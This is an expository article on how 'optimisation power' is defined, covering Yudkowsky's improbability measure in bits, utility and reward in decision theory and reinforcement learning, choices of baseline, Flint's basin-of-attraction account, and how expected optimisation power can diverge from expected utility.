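# Optimisation power and reward maximisation: how an agent's power to optimise is defined, and whether it differs from maximising reward

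## Agents, outcomes, utility and reward

Optimisation power is a numerical measure of how strongly an agent pushes the world towards outcomes that it ranks highly. An agent is anything whose choice of action affects what happens, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. The idea comes from writing about artificial intelligence, where people want to compare the strength of very different systems. It uses concepts from decision theory, which studies rational choice. There is a closely related idea in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback on its actions.

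If two agents play Tetris, and one clears forty rows while the other clears twenty-five, the first gets more reward, in a sense that reinforcement learning already defines precisely. It also seems to optimise more. Reward is less useful for comparing an agent that plays Tetris with one that sells concert tickets, because there is no standard way to convert rows into money. It also doesn't show skill if the game is so easy that random key presses clear forty rows. A separate measure of optimisation power might handle such cases, or it might turn out to be the same as expected reward. Finding out requires exact definitions of both.

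### Where the term comes from

The term in this sense goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. In the September blog post *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring a mind by how improbable its results would be if they were picked at random. He developed the idea further six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Other writers have used the term differently. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) applied it to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses it for the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Bostrom sets the rate of change in intelligence equal to optimisation power divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement.

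In October 2014 a user of LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's posts, complained in *What is optimization power, formally?* that Bostrom's book relies on the term without defining it. The user had checked every index entry and found only that equation, which explains one vague quantity by another. The complaint seems right about Bostrom. A reading group's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, labels the equation true by definition, and Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, noted that Bostrom supplies no units for any of its terms. An observed rate of growth therefore determines only the ratio of power to recalcitrance, not the value of either. The complaint is weaker against Yudkowsky, whose posts contain a formula, though it needs an ordering of outcomes and a measure of their probability to yield a number. Someone replied on the forum with a suggestion to use regret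 instead, a reward-based measure equal to the payoff of the best possible strategy minus the payoff of the strategy under consideration.

### Preferences and utility

An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines such an ordering by two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

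Each condition rules out some real cases. Probably not everyone can rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. In evolution, gene variant A may displace B, B may displace C, and C may displace A. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky refused to count a process that goes round such a cycle as optimising, because there is no consistent ranking of outcomes for it to move up.

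A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do, but such numbers can't reliably rank gambles. For example, a coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, which beats the average of 2.5 for a coin flip between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher. An agent whose actions have uncertain results therefore needs numbers that represent the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes as well as their order.

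Preferences over gambles supply what is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the case of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Offer a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and otherwise Amsterdam, and vary the probability until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok gets 3/4. This is also the lottery's expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability:

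$$EU(L)=\sum_k p_k\,u(o_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that lottery $L$ yields outcome $o_k$.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent chooses as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in preference, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability $p$ and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. People often violate independence in experiments, in a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, so the theorem sets a standard of consistency and does not describe everyone's behaviour.

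The choice of 0 and 1 for the traveller's utilities was arbitrary. If Amsterdam had utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have utility 4, and every choice would stay the same. In general, replacing $u$ with $u' = au + b$, for any constant $b$ and any positive $a$, changes the expected utility of every lottery from $EU$ to $a\,EU + b$, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. Other changes can alter that ranking, even if they keep the outcomes in order. For example, squaring the traveller's original utilities lowers Bangkok's from 3/4 to 9/16, while the lottery that the traveller finds just as good still has an expected utility of 3/4.

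So a utility function is unique only up to a shift and a positive scale. Bangkok is at 4 and Amsterdam at 1 on the second scale, but it makes no sense to call Bangkok four times as good, because Amsterdam is at 0 on the first. The ratio of one difference to another does not change with the scale. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is 3/4 of the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the first scale, and (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4 on the second. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 LessWrong post, says that "only ratios of differences in utility are real".

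If one agent raises its utility by 5 and another by 50, we cannot tell which did more, because multiplying the first agent's utilities by twenty would describe the same preferences and reverse the comparison. A measure of optimisation power that changes under such rescaling therefore partly reflects the choice of scale. Even two agents with identical preferences over every lottery may differ in how much is at stake for them, since one agent's outcomes may range from torment to delight and the other's from bad to slightly less bad.

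### Reward, return and value

Utility is a way of describing preferences. Arbital's online explainer *Utility function* stresses that an agent that likes chocolate ice cream wants the ice cream, not something further called utility. The agent need not represent the function in its head or its code. In reinforcement learning, reward is a different sort of number, which the agent receives step by step as it acts.

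The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which Van Roy (2025) describes in *Objectives*. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the two determine the probabilities of the next state. In Tetris, the state is the configuration of the board, and the actions are left, right, drop and none. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state or after each history. The reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action. Somebody has to choose this function, and one game allows several natural choices. In Tetris, the reward might be the number of rows that a move clears, or it might be a large negative number for the move that ends the game and zero for every other move.

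The return combines the rewards of a whole run into one number. Usually later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, the return is

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_{t+1},$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action at step $t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, three rewards of 1 followed by nothing make a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

A policy may produce a high return on one run and a low one on the next, because chance enters through the world and sometimes through the policy too. The agent has to settle on a policy before the rewards arrive, so the comparison between policies uses expectations. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is its expected return:

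$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G \mid S_0=s\,\right].$$

To "maximise reward" is to choose the policy with the highest expected return. An agent that takes the largest immediate reward at each step may fail to do this, and so may an agent that gets a high return by luck. Sometimes no policy has the highest expected return. For example, if the actions are the positive integers and action $a$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/a$, then every action has a better one. Van Roy treats such cases as pathological and very rare in practice.

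If a whole run counts as an outcome and its return as that outcome's utility, an agent that maximises expected return also maximises expected utility. Whether that utility function matches what anyone wants depends on the reward values. Van Roy describes an investor who divides wealth between saving and consumption. If the reward is the amount consumed, the best policy risks dire poverty later. A reward that rises more and more slowly with consumption leads to more sensible behaviour. The reward has to reflect attitudes to gambles, as the traveller's utilities did.

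Rewards, like utilities, can be multiplied by a positive constant without changing the ranking of policies, but adding a constant is only sometimes safe. If runs never end, adding $c$ to every reward preserves the ranking, since each return grows by the same $c/(1-\gamma)$. But when the agent's actions can affect how long a run lasts, adding a constant can change the ranking. For example, a bonus of 1 per step in Tetris favours policies that prolong the game.

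The reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a reward signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes, but this is true only of goals with a particular structure. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms can be expressed as a reward function, though that function may depend on the entire history. Preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom if the agent is to compute the reward from its latest experience alone. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to such requirements because stating a goal as a reward rules out goals that leave some outcomes incomparable.

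### Bits and KL divergence

Improbability can be measured on a scale with a fixed zero and unit. An event of probability $p$ has an improbability of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so each further bit halves the probability. One chance in eight is 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, and one in a million is about 20 bits, because 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. The bits of independent events add up, so a one-in-eight event and an independent one-in-four event have a combined improbability of 5 bits, or one chance in 32.

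Certainty is 0 bits and a fair coin flip is 1 bit, whatever the subject. Utility has no such fixed points, which explains much of the appeal of measuring optimisation in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* aims to find one consistent scale for very different settings, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did for information. Yudkowsky's measure expresses in bits how improbable a result at least as good as the one the agent achieved would be without the agent's efforts.

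The scale requires a baseline probability distribution because it measures how improbable an outcome is. The baseline gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent did not act, acted by default or acted at random. These assumptions can produce very different baselines. For example, a night watchman who does nothing leaves a building in a very different state from one who presses buttons at random.

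Bits can also express how far one whole distribution departs from another. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_o P(o)\,\log_2\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}.$$

For each outcome, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under $P$ than under $Q$, then average these logarithms with the probabilities in $P$ as weights. Let $Q$ be a fair coin and $P$ a coin that lands heads three times in four. Then

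$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac32+\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac12\approx 0.19\text{ bits}.$$

Swapping the two coins gives about 0.21 bits, so KL divergence is not symmetric and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If $P$ instead always lands heads, $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is 1 bit, but $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is infinite, because the fair coin can land tails and $P$ cannot.

A coin that always lands tails is also 1 bit away from a fair one. An agent that wanted heads but always brought about tails would have shifted the distribution as far as an agent that always got heads. KL divergence measures how far the distribution is from the baseline, regardless of the agent's preferences.

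### The three-outcome example

An agent faces three possible outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. These are the traveller's Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, with every utility multiplied by four. Under the baseline distribution, each outcome has probability one third. The agent can take either a sure action, which yields the outcome with utility 3, or a gamble, which yields the outcome with utility 0 or the one with utility 4 with equal probability.

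| | Chance of 0 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/3 |
| Sure action | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gamble | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the sure action, as does one that maximises expected reward if 0, 3 and 4 are the rewards for a single step. The gamble falls below even the baseline, but it is the only action that can produce the best outcome.

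## Optimisation power as the improbability of a result

Yudkowsky's measure scores a result by how unlikely anything as good would be under the baseline distribution. To calculate it, list every outcome that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, including that outcome itself and any ties. Add up the baseline probabilities of the outcomes on the list, then take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total:

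$$OP(x)=-\log_2\sum_{y\,\succeq\,x}p(y),$$

where $x$ is the outcome achieved, $p(y)$ is the baseline probability of outcome $y$, and $y\succeq x$ means that the agent ranks $y$ at least as high as $x$. In the three-outcome example the scores are:

| Outcome achieved | Outcomes at least as good | Their baseline probability | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 2/3 | 0.585 bits |
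| 4 | 4 | 1/3 | 1.585 bits |

So the sure action always scores 0.585 bits, while the gamble scores 0 or 1.585 depending on the outcome. (Averaging those two scores is a further step, with its own difficulties.) The worst outcome always scores 0, which is the lowest possible score, so an agent can't score negatively for making things worse than they would have been. The highest possible score depends only on how likely the best outcome was to begin with, so even the most skilled agent can't score more than 1.585 bits here. The sizes of the utilities don't matter either, and all three scores would stay the same if the best outcome had a utility of 4,000 instead of 4.

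A score of 1.585 bits isn't impressive, since the baseline produces the best outcome one time in three without an agent. In general, chance alone yields $k$ bits or more with probability at most $2^{-k}$, which at 20 bits is about one in a million. Yudkowsky's examples involve much larger scores. One, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, is shuffling the letters of a book at random until they form a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take far more than a trillion attempts. Another, in *Optimization*, is a Toyota Corolla. It contains roughly $10^{29}$ atoms, and almost no arrangement of those atoms is a car. The Corolla's score is enormous even though faster and safer cars are possible, because all the better arrangements together make up a minute fraction of the possibilities.

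Yudkowsky also describes optimisation power as negative entropy relative to a preference ordering. Suppose a single switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it points. An agent that forces the switch into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty, but by the second law of thermodynamics a bit of entropy has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The agent cares about the switch and not the photon, so it prefers the result. If its preferences covered every photon as closely as the switch, the second law would rule out optimisation.

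### Surprise as evidence of an optimiser

In Bayesian terms, the score also measures how much a result this good would surprise an observer who believed that no optimiser was present. A result that is very surprising under one hypothesis usually favours some rival hypothesis, so Yudkowsky treats a highly optimised result as strong evidence of a process that optimised it.

This only works if the observer knows something about the ordering independently of the result. Thirty coin flips always produce some string of heads and tails, and each string has a probability of one in $2^{30}$. If we suppose afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that string, the result scores 30 bits. *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page from Alex Altair's research group Dovetail, lists such trivial targets among the hard cases that a good definition has to resolve.

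Yudkowsky answers that we should treat a system as having aims only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the total message needed to describe what happens. For the thirty flips it doesn't, because stating what the mind wanted means writing out the whole string, which takes as many bits as it saves. But if a robot leaves a ball in the same one of 1,024 equally likely squares on each of five days, listing the squares day by day takes 50 bits. Naming the square once takes 10 bits, plus a few more to state that the robot wants the ball there and can get it there.

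But "the ball always ends up in that square" is just as short and mentions no aims. Yudkowsky therefore adds a second condition, that no better description leaves out optimisation. Saying that a coin wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does. Mentioning the robot's aim is useful if, for example, someone moves the furniture every night and nobody can predict the robot's route, but the ball still reaches its square. Similarly, it is far easier to predict that the chess computer Deep Blue will win a game than to predict its moves. On a billiards table, by contrast, nobody can normally predict where the balls will stop without working through all the collisions on the way.

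Both conditions depend on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to refer to people's aims, because it could predict their behaviour from the mechanics of their brains.

Often the observer also has to infer the system's preferences. The observer then uses some of the evidence to infer those preferences and some to infer the system's power, and the remaining observations have to justify both assumptions. The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that, without a narrow enough prior over possible preferences, any behaviour might count as optimising something. Yudkowsky replied that most things people usefully call optimisers have preferences that stay stable for longer than people observe them, and that expecting such stability is enough of a prior. Preferences inferred from earlier behaviour can then help to predict later behaviour. That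 seems a fair answer for a chess program, which plays many games, but it helps less when there is only a single result.

The step from surprise to evidence has a separate problem, which a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared to the fallacy behind p-values. The score uses the probability of a result *at least* this good, whereas Bayes' theorem compares the probability of the actual result with and without an optimiser. Suppose we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence that no optimiser is present, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

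The three-outcome example illustrates the gap. Suppose the only optimiser that might be present maximises expected utility, and so takes the sure action. The outcome worth 3 has probability 1 if this optimiser is present and 1/3 if it isn't, so seeing that outcome triples the odds that the optimiser is present. The outcome worth 4 has the highest score, but seeing it proves that the optimiser is absent, because this optimiser would never produce it.

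The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky's reading works if an optimiser is equally likely to exert any number of bits. The likelihood ratio then doubles with each extra bit, given a fine enough range of outcomes. Equal likelihood is a strong assumption, and the post doesn't state it. Without it, the score still describes how good a result was relative to the baseline, but its strength as evidence depends on what the possible optimisers would do.

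### Effort, intelligence and wealth

The formula doesn't include how the agent got its result, so Yudkowsky doesn't identify optimisation power with intelligence. In *Optimization* he recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought that these resources should count against a system's intelligence, not towards it. He suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. By that standard evolution is stupid. It produced butterflies, which human engineers can't yet build, but it needed a global ecosystem and billions of years. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds that intelligence has to work across domains.

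However, dividing bits by resources gives odd results. An agent that tries options at random and keeps the best needs about a thousand tries to reach 10 bits and about a million to reach 20. That is about 0.01 bits per try in the shorter run and 0.00002 in the longer one, so by this measure the same procedure is about 500 times less intelligent when it runs for longer.

Some readers thought the measure of power should include effort. One of them, Tim Tyler, complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials, one of the usual ways to judge an optimisation process, and depends mostly on the size of the problem space. His complaint has some merit. Turning a dial to its lowest setting scores about 10 bits if the dial has a thousand settings and about 20 if it has a million, though the effort is the same. And if effort doesn't count, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which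 tries every option.

Tyler returned to the point in a 2012 forum thread, *How to measure optimisation power*, where he objected to giving "a brain-dead algorithm full marks" and cited a related objection by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The researcher Stuart Armstrong replied that the score already reflects limits of time and memory, because it depends on the outcome the agent achieves. For example, if someone will smash an AI in a year unless it has produced something, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search it doesn't finish, it scores zero. Tyler answered that exhaustive search would then have one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. Armstrong agreed that an algorithm on its own has no definite score, because the score belongs to a whole system, including the code, the hardware and the power supply.

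Armstrong's reply works if the aim is to record what a particular machine did, but it doesn't make the score a guide to how hard the task was. Another contributor to the thread compared two problems. The first is to find the number that, added to a given number, makes a given total. The second is to find true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that give the formula a chosen value. No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve the second problem quickly for large formulas. With suitable numbers and formulas, a random guess is equally likely to solve either problem, so a pocket calculator scores as highly on the first as a revolutionary machine does on the second.

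A reader had already raised a version of this complaint under Yudkowsky's original post. The reader described two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and one with many, and thought that finding the highest peak took more power in the second. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which depends on the searcher. Natural selection and a human engineer search a space of designs differently, so a problem that is easy for one may be too hard for the other. He was measuring only the size of the target. This is consistent, but it makes "power" a slightly misleading name, since most people would expect a powerful agent to be good at hard things.

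Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, and asked what distinguishes them from intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain, so the objection still applies to the raw score. Another commenter called wealth a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone pays for the work of the engineers who designed it. That explains where the bits came from, but the buyer still gets the high score.

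One way to separate an agent's contribution from that of its money is to include the money in the baseline. Suppose that one person in 1,024 has a house by the sea, but one in four people with a certain fortune has one. Someone with that fortune who wants such a house and gets it scores 10 bits against the whole population, but only 2 bits against people who are equally rich. The other 8 bits reflect the money. The same method would work for tools, colleagues or inherited knowledge, though with enough of them in the baseline there may be little left to credit to the agent. Yudkowsky preferred to speak of optimisation "processes" partly for this reason, pointing out that a nuclear power station takes an economy and a history of science to build.

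### Choosing the baseline

Every score depends on the choice of baseline, and the house by the sea gets two scores because it has two baselines. The next table applies four baselines to the three-outcome example. The first is the usual one, which treats all outcomes as equally likely. The second assumes that doing nothing nearly always leads to the worst outcome. The third chooses between the sure action and the gamble by a coin flip. The fourth gives the sure action three times the weight of the gamble, on the assumption that it is the simpler policy.

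| Baseline | Chance of 0 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting outcomes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.585 | 1.585 |
| Doing nothing | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.64 | 6.64 |
| Random action | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.415 | 2 |
| Simple policies favoured | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 0.193 | 3 |

The outcome worth 3 scores 29 times as much under the second baseline as under the fourth. The order of the outcomes is the same under every baseline, but the number of bits means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

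Yudkowsky first measured optimisation power by counting outcomes, for cases with a finite list of possibilities. The score depends on how finely the list divides them. If someone describes the worst outcome in more detail and lists it as ten separate outcomes, the total becomes twelve, and the score for the outcome worth 3 rises from 0.585 to 2.585 bits, though nothing in the world has changed. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list that starts with the laws of physics holding and continues with a huge number of ways of breaking them. Any ordering that ranks the first item highest then makes the world look like a very powerful optimiser.

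Probabilities avoid this problem, because if an outcome is split into ten, the ten probabilities still add up to the original one. The post therefore uses a default distribution, interpreted as an observer's beliefs about what will happen if the agent doesn't act or takes some default action. A commenter on the post gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the chance of the room being tidy without the robot is 1 in 2,048, a tidy room counts as 11 bits of optimisation. An observer who puts that chance at one in a million would credit the robot with about 20 bits, and one who thinks the room can't become tidy without the robot would credit it with infinitely many.

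It is easy to define a world without a robot, which can be left in its box, but harder to define one without natural selection or a forest fire. The matter composing the optimiser could be missing, present but inert, or never have existed, and these assumptions lead to different probabilities for the result. The result must also be described loosely enough to fit the worlds with and without the optimiser. A tidy room with a robot in it can't come about in a world without the robot, so the comparison has to be between tidy rooms in general. But a looser description may leave out more of the agent's effects.

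The procedure is also partly circular. Someone who knows homing pigeons expects the bird to get home whichever way it sets off, so its arrival is no surprise. To find it surprising, the observer has to ignore the bird's goal but still account for the wind, the terrain and the strength of its wings, which requires already knowing that the bird is the agent. So the measure can be used to quantify the optimisation power of an agent that someone has identified, but it isn't much use for finding agents.

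*A universal score for optimizers* (levin, 2018) replaces the agent's choice with a random one, which avoids having to imagine the world without the agent. The aim was to be able to say that the program AlphaZero is better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess. The score is minus the logarithm of the fraction of available actions that are at least as good as the one the agent took. For example, if an agent wants the highest number and picks 8 from the numbers 1 to 10, three of the ten actions do at least as well, so the score is 1.74 bits.

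For small problems, one can estimate the fraction by trying actions at random. This doesn't work for chess, because the sample would never include a strategy as good as a strong player's. Random action is also a low standard for some tasks. In surgery, moving the scalpel at random would kill the patient, so a surgeon who did nothing would score well.

Alex Mennen pointed out in a comment that merging similar actions changes the score. Suppose that one of ten buttons opens a safe and the other nine do nothing. Pressing the right button scores 3.32 bits, but it scores only 1 bit if the nine useless actions are merged into one, "press a wrong button". The measure in the levin post therefore depends on how actions are divided, just as counting outcomes depends on how outcomes are divided. The post's author agreed but had no solid solution.

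Vanessa Kosoy suggested choosing at random among computer programs instead, with each extra bit of length halving a program's probability. She meant this to deal with repeated choices, but it also helps with Mennen's problem. If a short program can translate between two descriptions of the actions, switching between them can change the score by only a few bits. An agent's score also can't exceed the length, in bits, of the shortest program that would do as well. For example, an agent that turns a dial to its lowest setting gets a low score however many settings the dial has, because a short program can do the same.

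Exhaustive search is also a short program, so Kosoy's baseline prevents this unsophisticated algorithm from getting an enormous score. But the baseline may limit scores too much. Perfect chess would score no more than the length of a program that searches every line of play, even if that program needed longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. To count speed as part of the achievement, we would have to restrict the baseline to programs that finish in time.

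### Does optimisation depend on what the observer knows?

All these baselines are probabilities, and probabilities may reflect an observer's ignorance. Garrett Baker objected in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that learning how an agent works would then make its results count as less optimised. Someone who writes an optimisation algorithm and knows where it will end up isn't surprised by the result, and an observer who knew everything wouldn't count anything as an optimiser.

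Altair replied that the measure is conditional on there being no optimiser. An observer who knows about the optimiser won't be surprised by the result, but can still ask how surprising it would have been without the optimiser. When Baker persisted, Altair distinguished a definition from a measure. He defines optimisation as the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and uses Yudkowsky's formula only to measure how much optimisation there is. Similarly, length measures how much of an object there is, but "object" doesn't mean "a thing that has length".

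This didn't satisfy another participant, who thought that the baseline, unlike length, depends on somebody's picture of the world. One answer was to treat the comparison as a controlled experiment. The experimenter records what happens in a messy room with the robot, then sets up the same room again and records what happens without it, so neither record depends on anyone's beliefs.

The experiment answers Baker's charge that knowledge makes all optimisation vanish, at least for systems that can be run twice. But it doesn't produce a sensible number of bits by itself. If the room always stays messy without the robot, the baseline probability of a tidy room is 0 and the robot's score is infinite. If the room always ends up tidy without it, the score is 0. A score between the two requires a baseline that gives good results some of the time, either because the world varies from one run to the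 next or because the observer can't tell what it will do. An observer who knew everything about a deterministic world could still recognise that the robot made a difference, but could only give it a score of 0 or infinity.

### Flint's account, which has no baseline

*Defining optimization* acknowledges that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, though people feel they know one when they see it. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint proposed a definition that doesn't use improbability. It applies to a whole physical system, without dividing it into an agent and a world. The system is an optimising system if it tends to reach a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, which Flint calls the basin of attraction, and still does so despite disturbances along the way.

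The first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x$ is the square root of two. If someone changes the guess to 1.8 while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if its data were overwritten like this. Flint mistakenly includes in the basin every number the computer can represent. From −1 the program goes to the negative root, and from 100, with the step size in Flint's code, the guesses diverge. But a basin doesn't have to include every number, and this one is still far larger than its target.

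A team of builders with materials and a plan is another optimising system. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day. A satellite has no such tendency, since a small push leaves it in a slightly different orbit for good.

Flint's account doesn't require imagining a world without evolution or drawing a boundary around the agent. A tree counts as an optimising system because it keeps growing upwards after losing a branch, although no separate part of it does the optimising. Flint's test also handles luck better than Yudkowsky's measure. Someone who wins a one-in-a-million lottery scores 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, but a slight disturbance to the draw would almost certainly have made them lose, so the win doesn't count as optimisation under Flint's test.

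Bottle caps are a standard hard case because they score highly on this measure, yet hardly anyone would call them optimisers. Water in an open bottle may end up almost anywhere, so keeping it in counts as an improbable result. Flint's definition more sensibly excludes the cap, because it doesn't bring water back from elsewhere. The water has to start in the bottle, so the basin (the set of starting states that lead to the target) is no larger than the target itself.

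A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley qualifies as an optimiser, which some people find too broad. Altair's group accepts this and regards agents as the more interesting class of optimisers. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier that would otherwise stop it, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. That system is also easier to retarget, because a tiny change to the robot's memory might send the ball to a different place, whereas no tiny change to the ball would.

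Flint's definition doesn't provide a single number. Robustness depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large each can be, and these have no common unit. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but perhaps not if someone changes a few bits in its computer. A tree can lose several branches but can't walk round an obstacle. The definition doesn't determine whether the car or the tree optimises more. One might get a number of bits by taking minus the logarithm of the target's size as a fraction of the basin's, but the answer would again depend on how one measures the sizes of sets of configurations.

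The definition also distinguishes only between configurations inside the target set and those outside it, so a near miss counts the same as a disaster. In the three-outcome example, if the target is the outcome worth 4, the outcomes worth 3 and 0 are equally failures. If the target includes the outcomes worth 3 and 4, reaching 4 counts no more than reaching 3. Yudkowsky's measure at least ranks the three outcomes.

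## Expected optimisation power of an action or policy

The gamble in the three-outcome example scores 1.585 bits on a lucky run and 0 on an unlucky one, even though the agent acts the same way both times. So a score for one outcome isn't a score for an agent. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* explained the difference with a puzzle like a very simple Rubik's cube. The puzzle has eight equally likely states, of which six are equally bad, one is better and one is best. A machine that always reaches the best state scores 3 bits. If it solves the puzzle twice, the scores add up to 6 bits, which seems wrong as a measure of the machine's strength because the machine hasn't changed.

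Dividing by the number of runs brings the figure back to 3, but an average over a few runs may still be misleading. Suppose another machine reaches the best state, worth 3 bits, 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise stops at the second-best, worth 2 bits. Its long-run average is almost 3 bits, but three unlucky runs could score 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2.33 bits.

The commenter's remedy was to average the score over everything the machine might do, weighted by probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimisation power of an action in the same way:

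$$EOP(a)=\sum_x p_a(x)\,OP(x),$$

where $p_a(x)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $x$, and $OP(x)$ is the rank-based score of that outcome. Two distributions enter the formula. The baseline fixes how many bits each outcome is worth, and the action fixes how often the agent collects them. The same formula scores a policy, using the probabilities of the outcomes that the policy produces. If a policy picks between two actions by a coin flip, its score is halfway between theirs.

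An ordering of outcomes is not enough to define the expected optimisation power of an action or policy. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), a post from the AI Safety Camp research programme, gives the example of two agents. One reaches the best state half the time and the third-best state otherwise. The other reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best state otherwise. The ranking of the four states doesn't determine which agent did better.

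If there are only four states, all equally likely under the baseline, they are worth 2, 1, 0.415 and 0 bits, and the agents average 1.21 and 0.99 bits. The first agent therefore scores higher, regardless of how much better each state is than the next. But if the second-best state is almost as good as the best and the third-best is a disaster, most people would prefer the second agent.

### The sure action and the gamble

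The three-outcome example has the same problem. The sure action always yields the outcome worth 3, so its expected optimisation power is 0.585 bits. The gamble yields 0 bits or 1.585 bits with equal chance, so it scores

$$\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times 1.585\approx 0.792\text{ bits}.$$

The gamble scores higher, although its expected utility is 2 and the sure action's is 3. The baseline itself averages (0 + 0.585 + 1.585)/3, or 0.723 bits, so an agent that leaves everything to chance also outscores one that takes the sure action, even though the sure action raises expected utility from 7/3 to 3.

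This happens because the measure replaces the utilities 0, 3 and 4 with 0, 0.585 and 1.585. The middle outcome is 75% of the way from the worst to the best in utility, but only 37% of the way in bits. The traveller from the first section needs a 75% chance of Cardiff before giving up a sure trip to Bangkok, but is treated as someone who would accept 37%. If a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam has a chance of Cardiff between those two figures, it has higher expected bits than the sure trip but lower expected utility.

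Armstrong gave a starker example in 2012, with eight equally likely outcomes that have utilities from 0 to 7. The second-best outcome scores 2 bits. A coin flip between the best outcome (3 bits) and the one with utility 4 (1 bit) also averages 2 bits. If the best outcome's utility rises to ten trillion, the coin flip becomes enormously better than the second-best outcome, but both still score 2 bits. If the second-best outcome's utility then rises to ten trillion minus one, getting it for certain is about twice as good as the coin flip, but both scores remain 2 bits.

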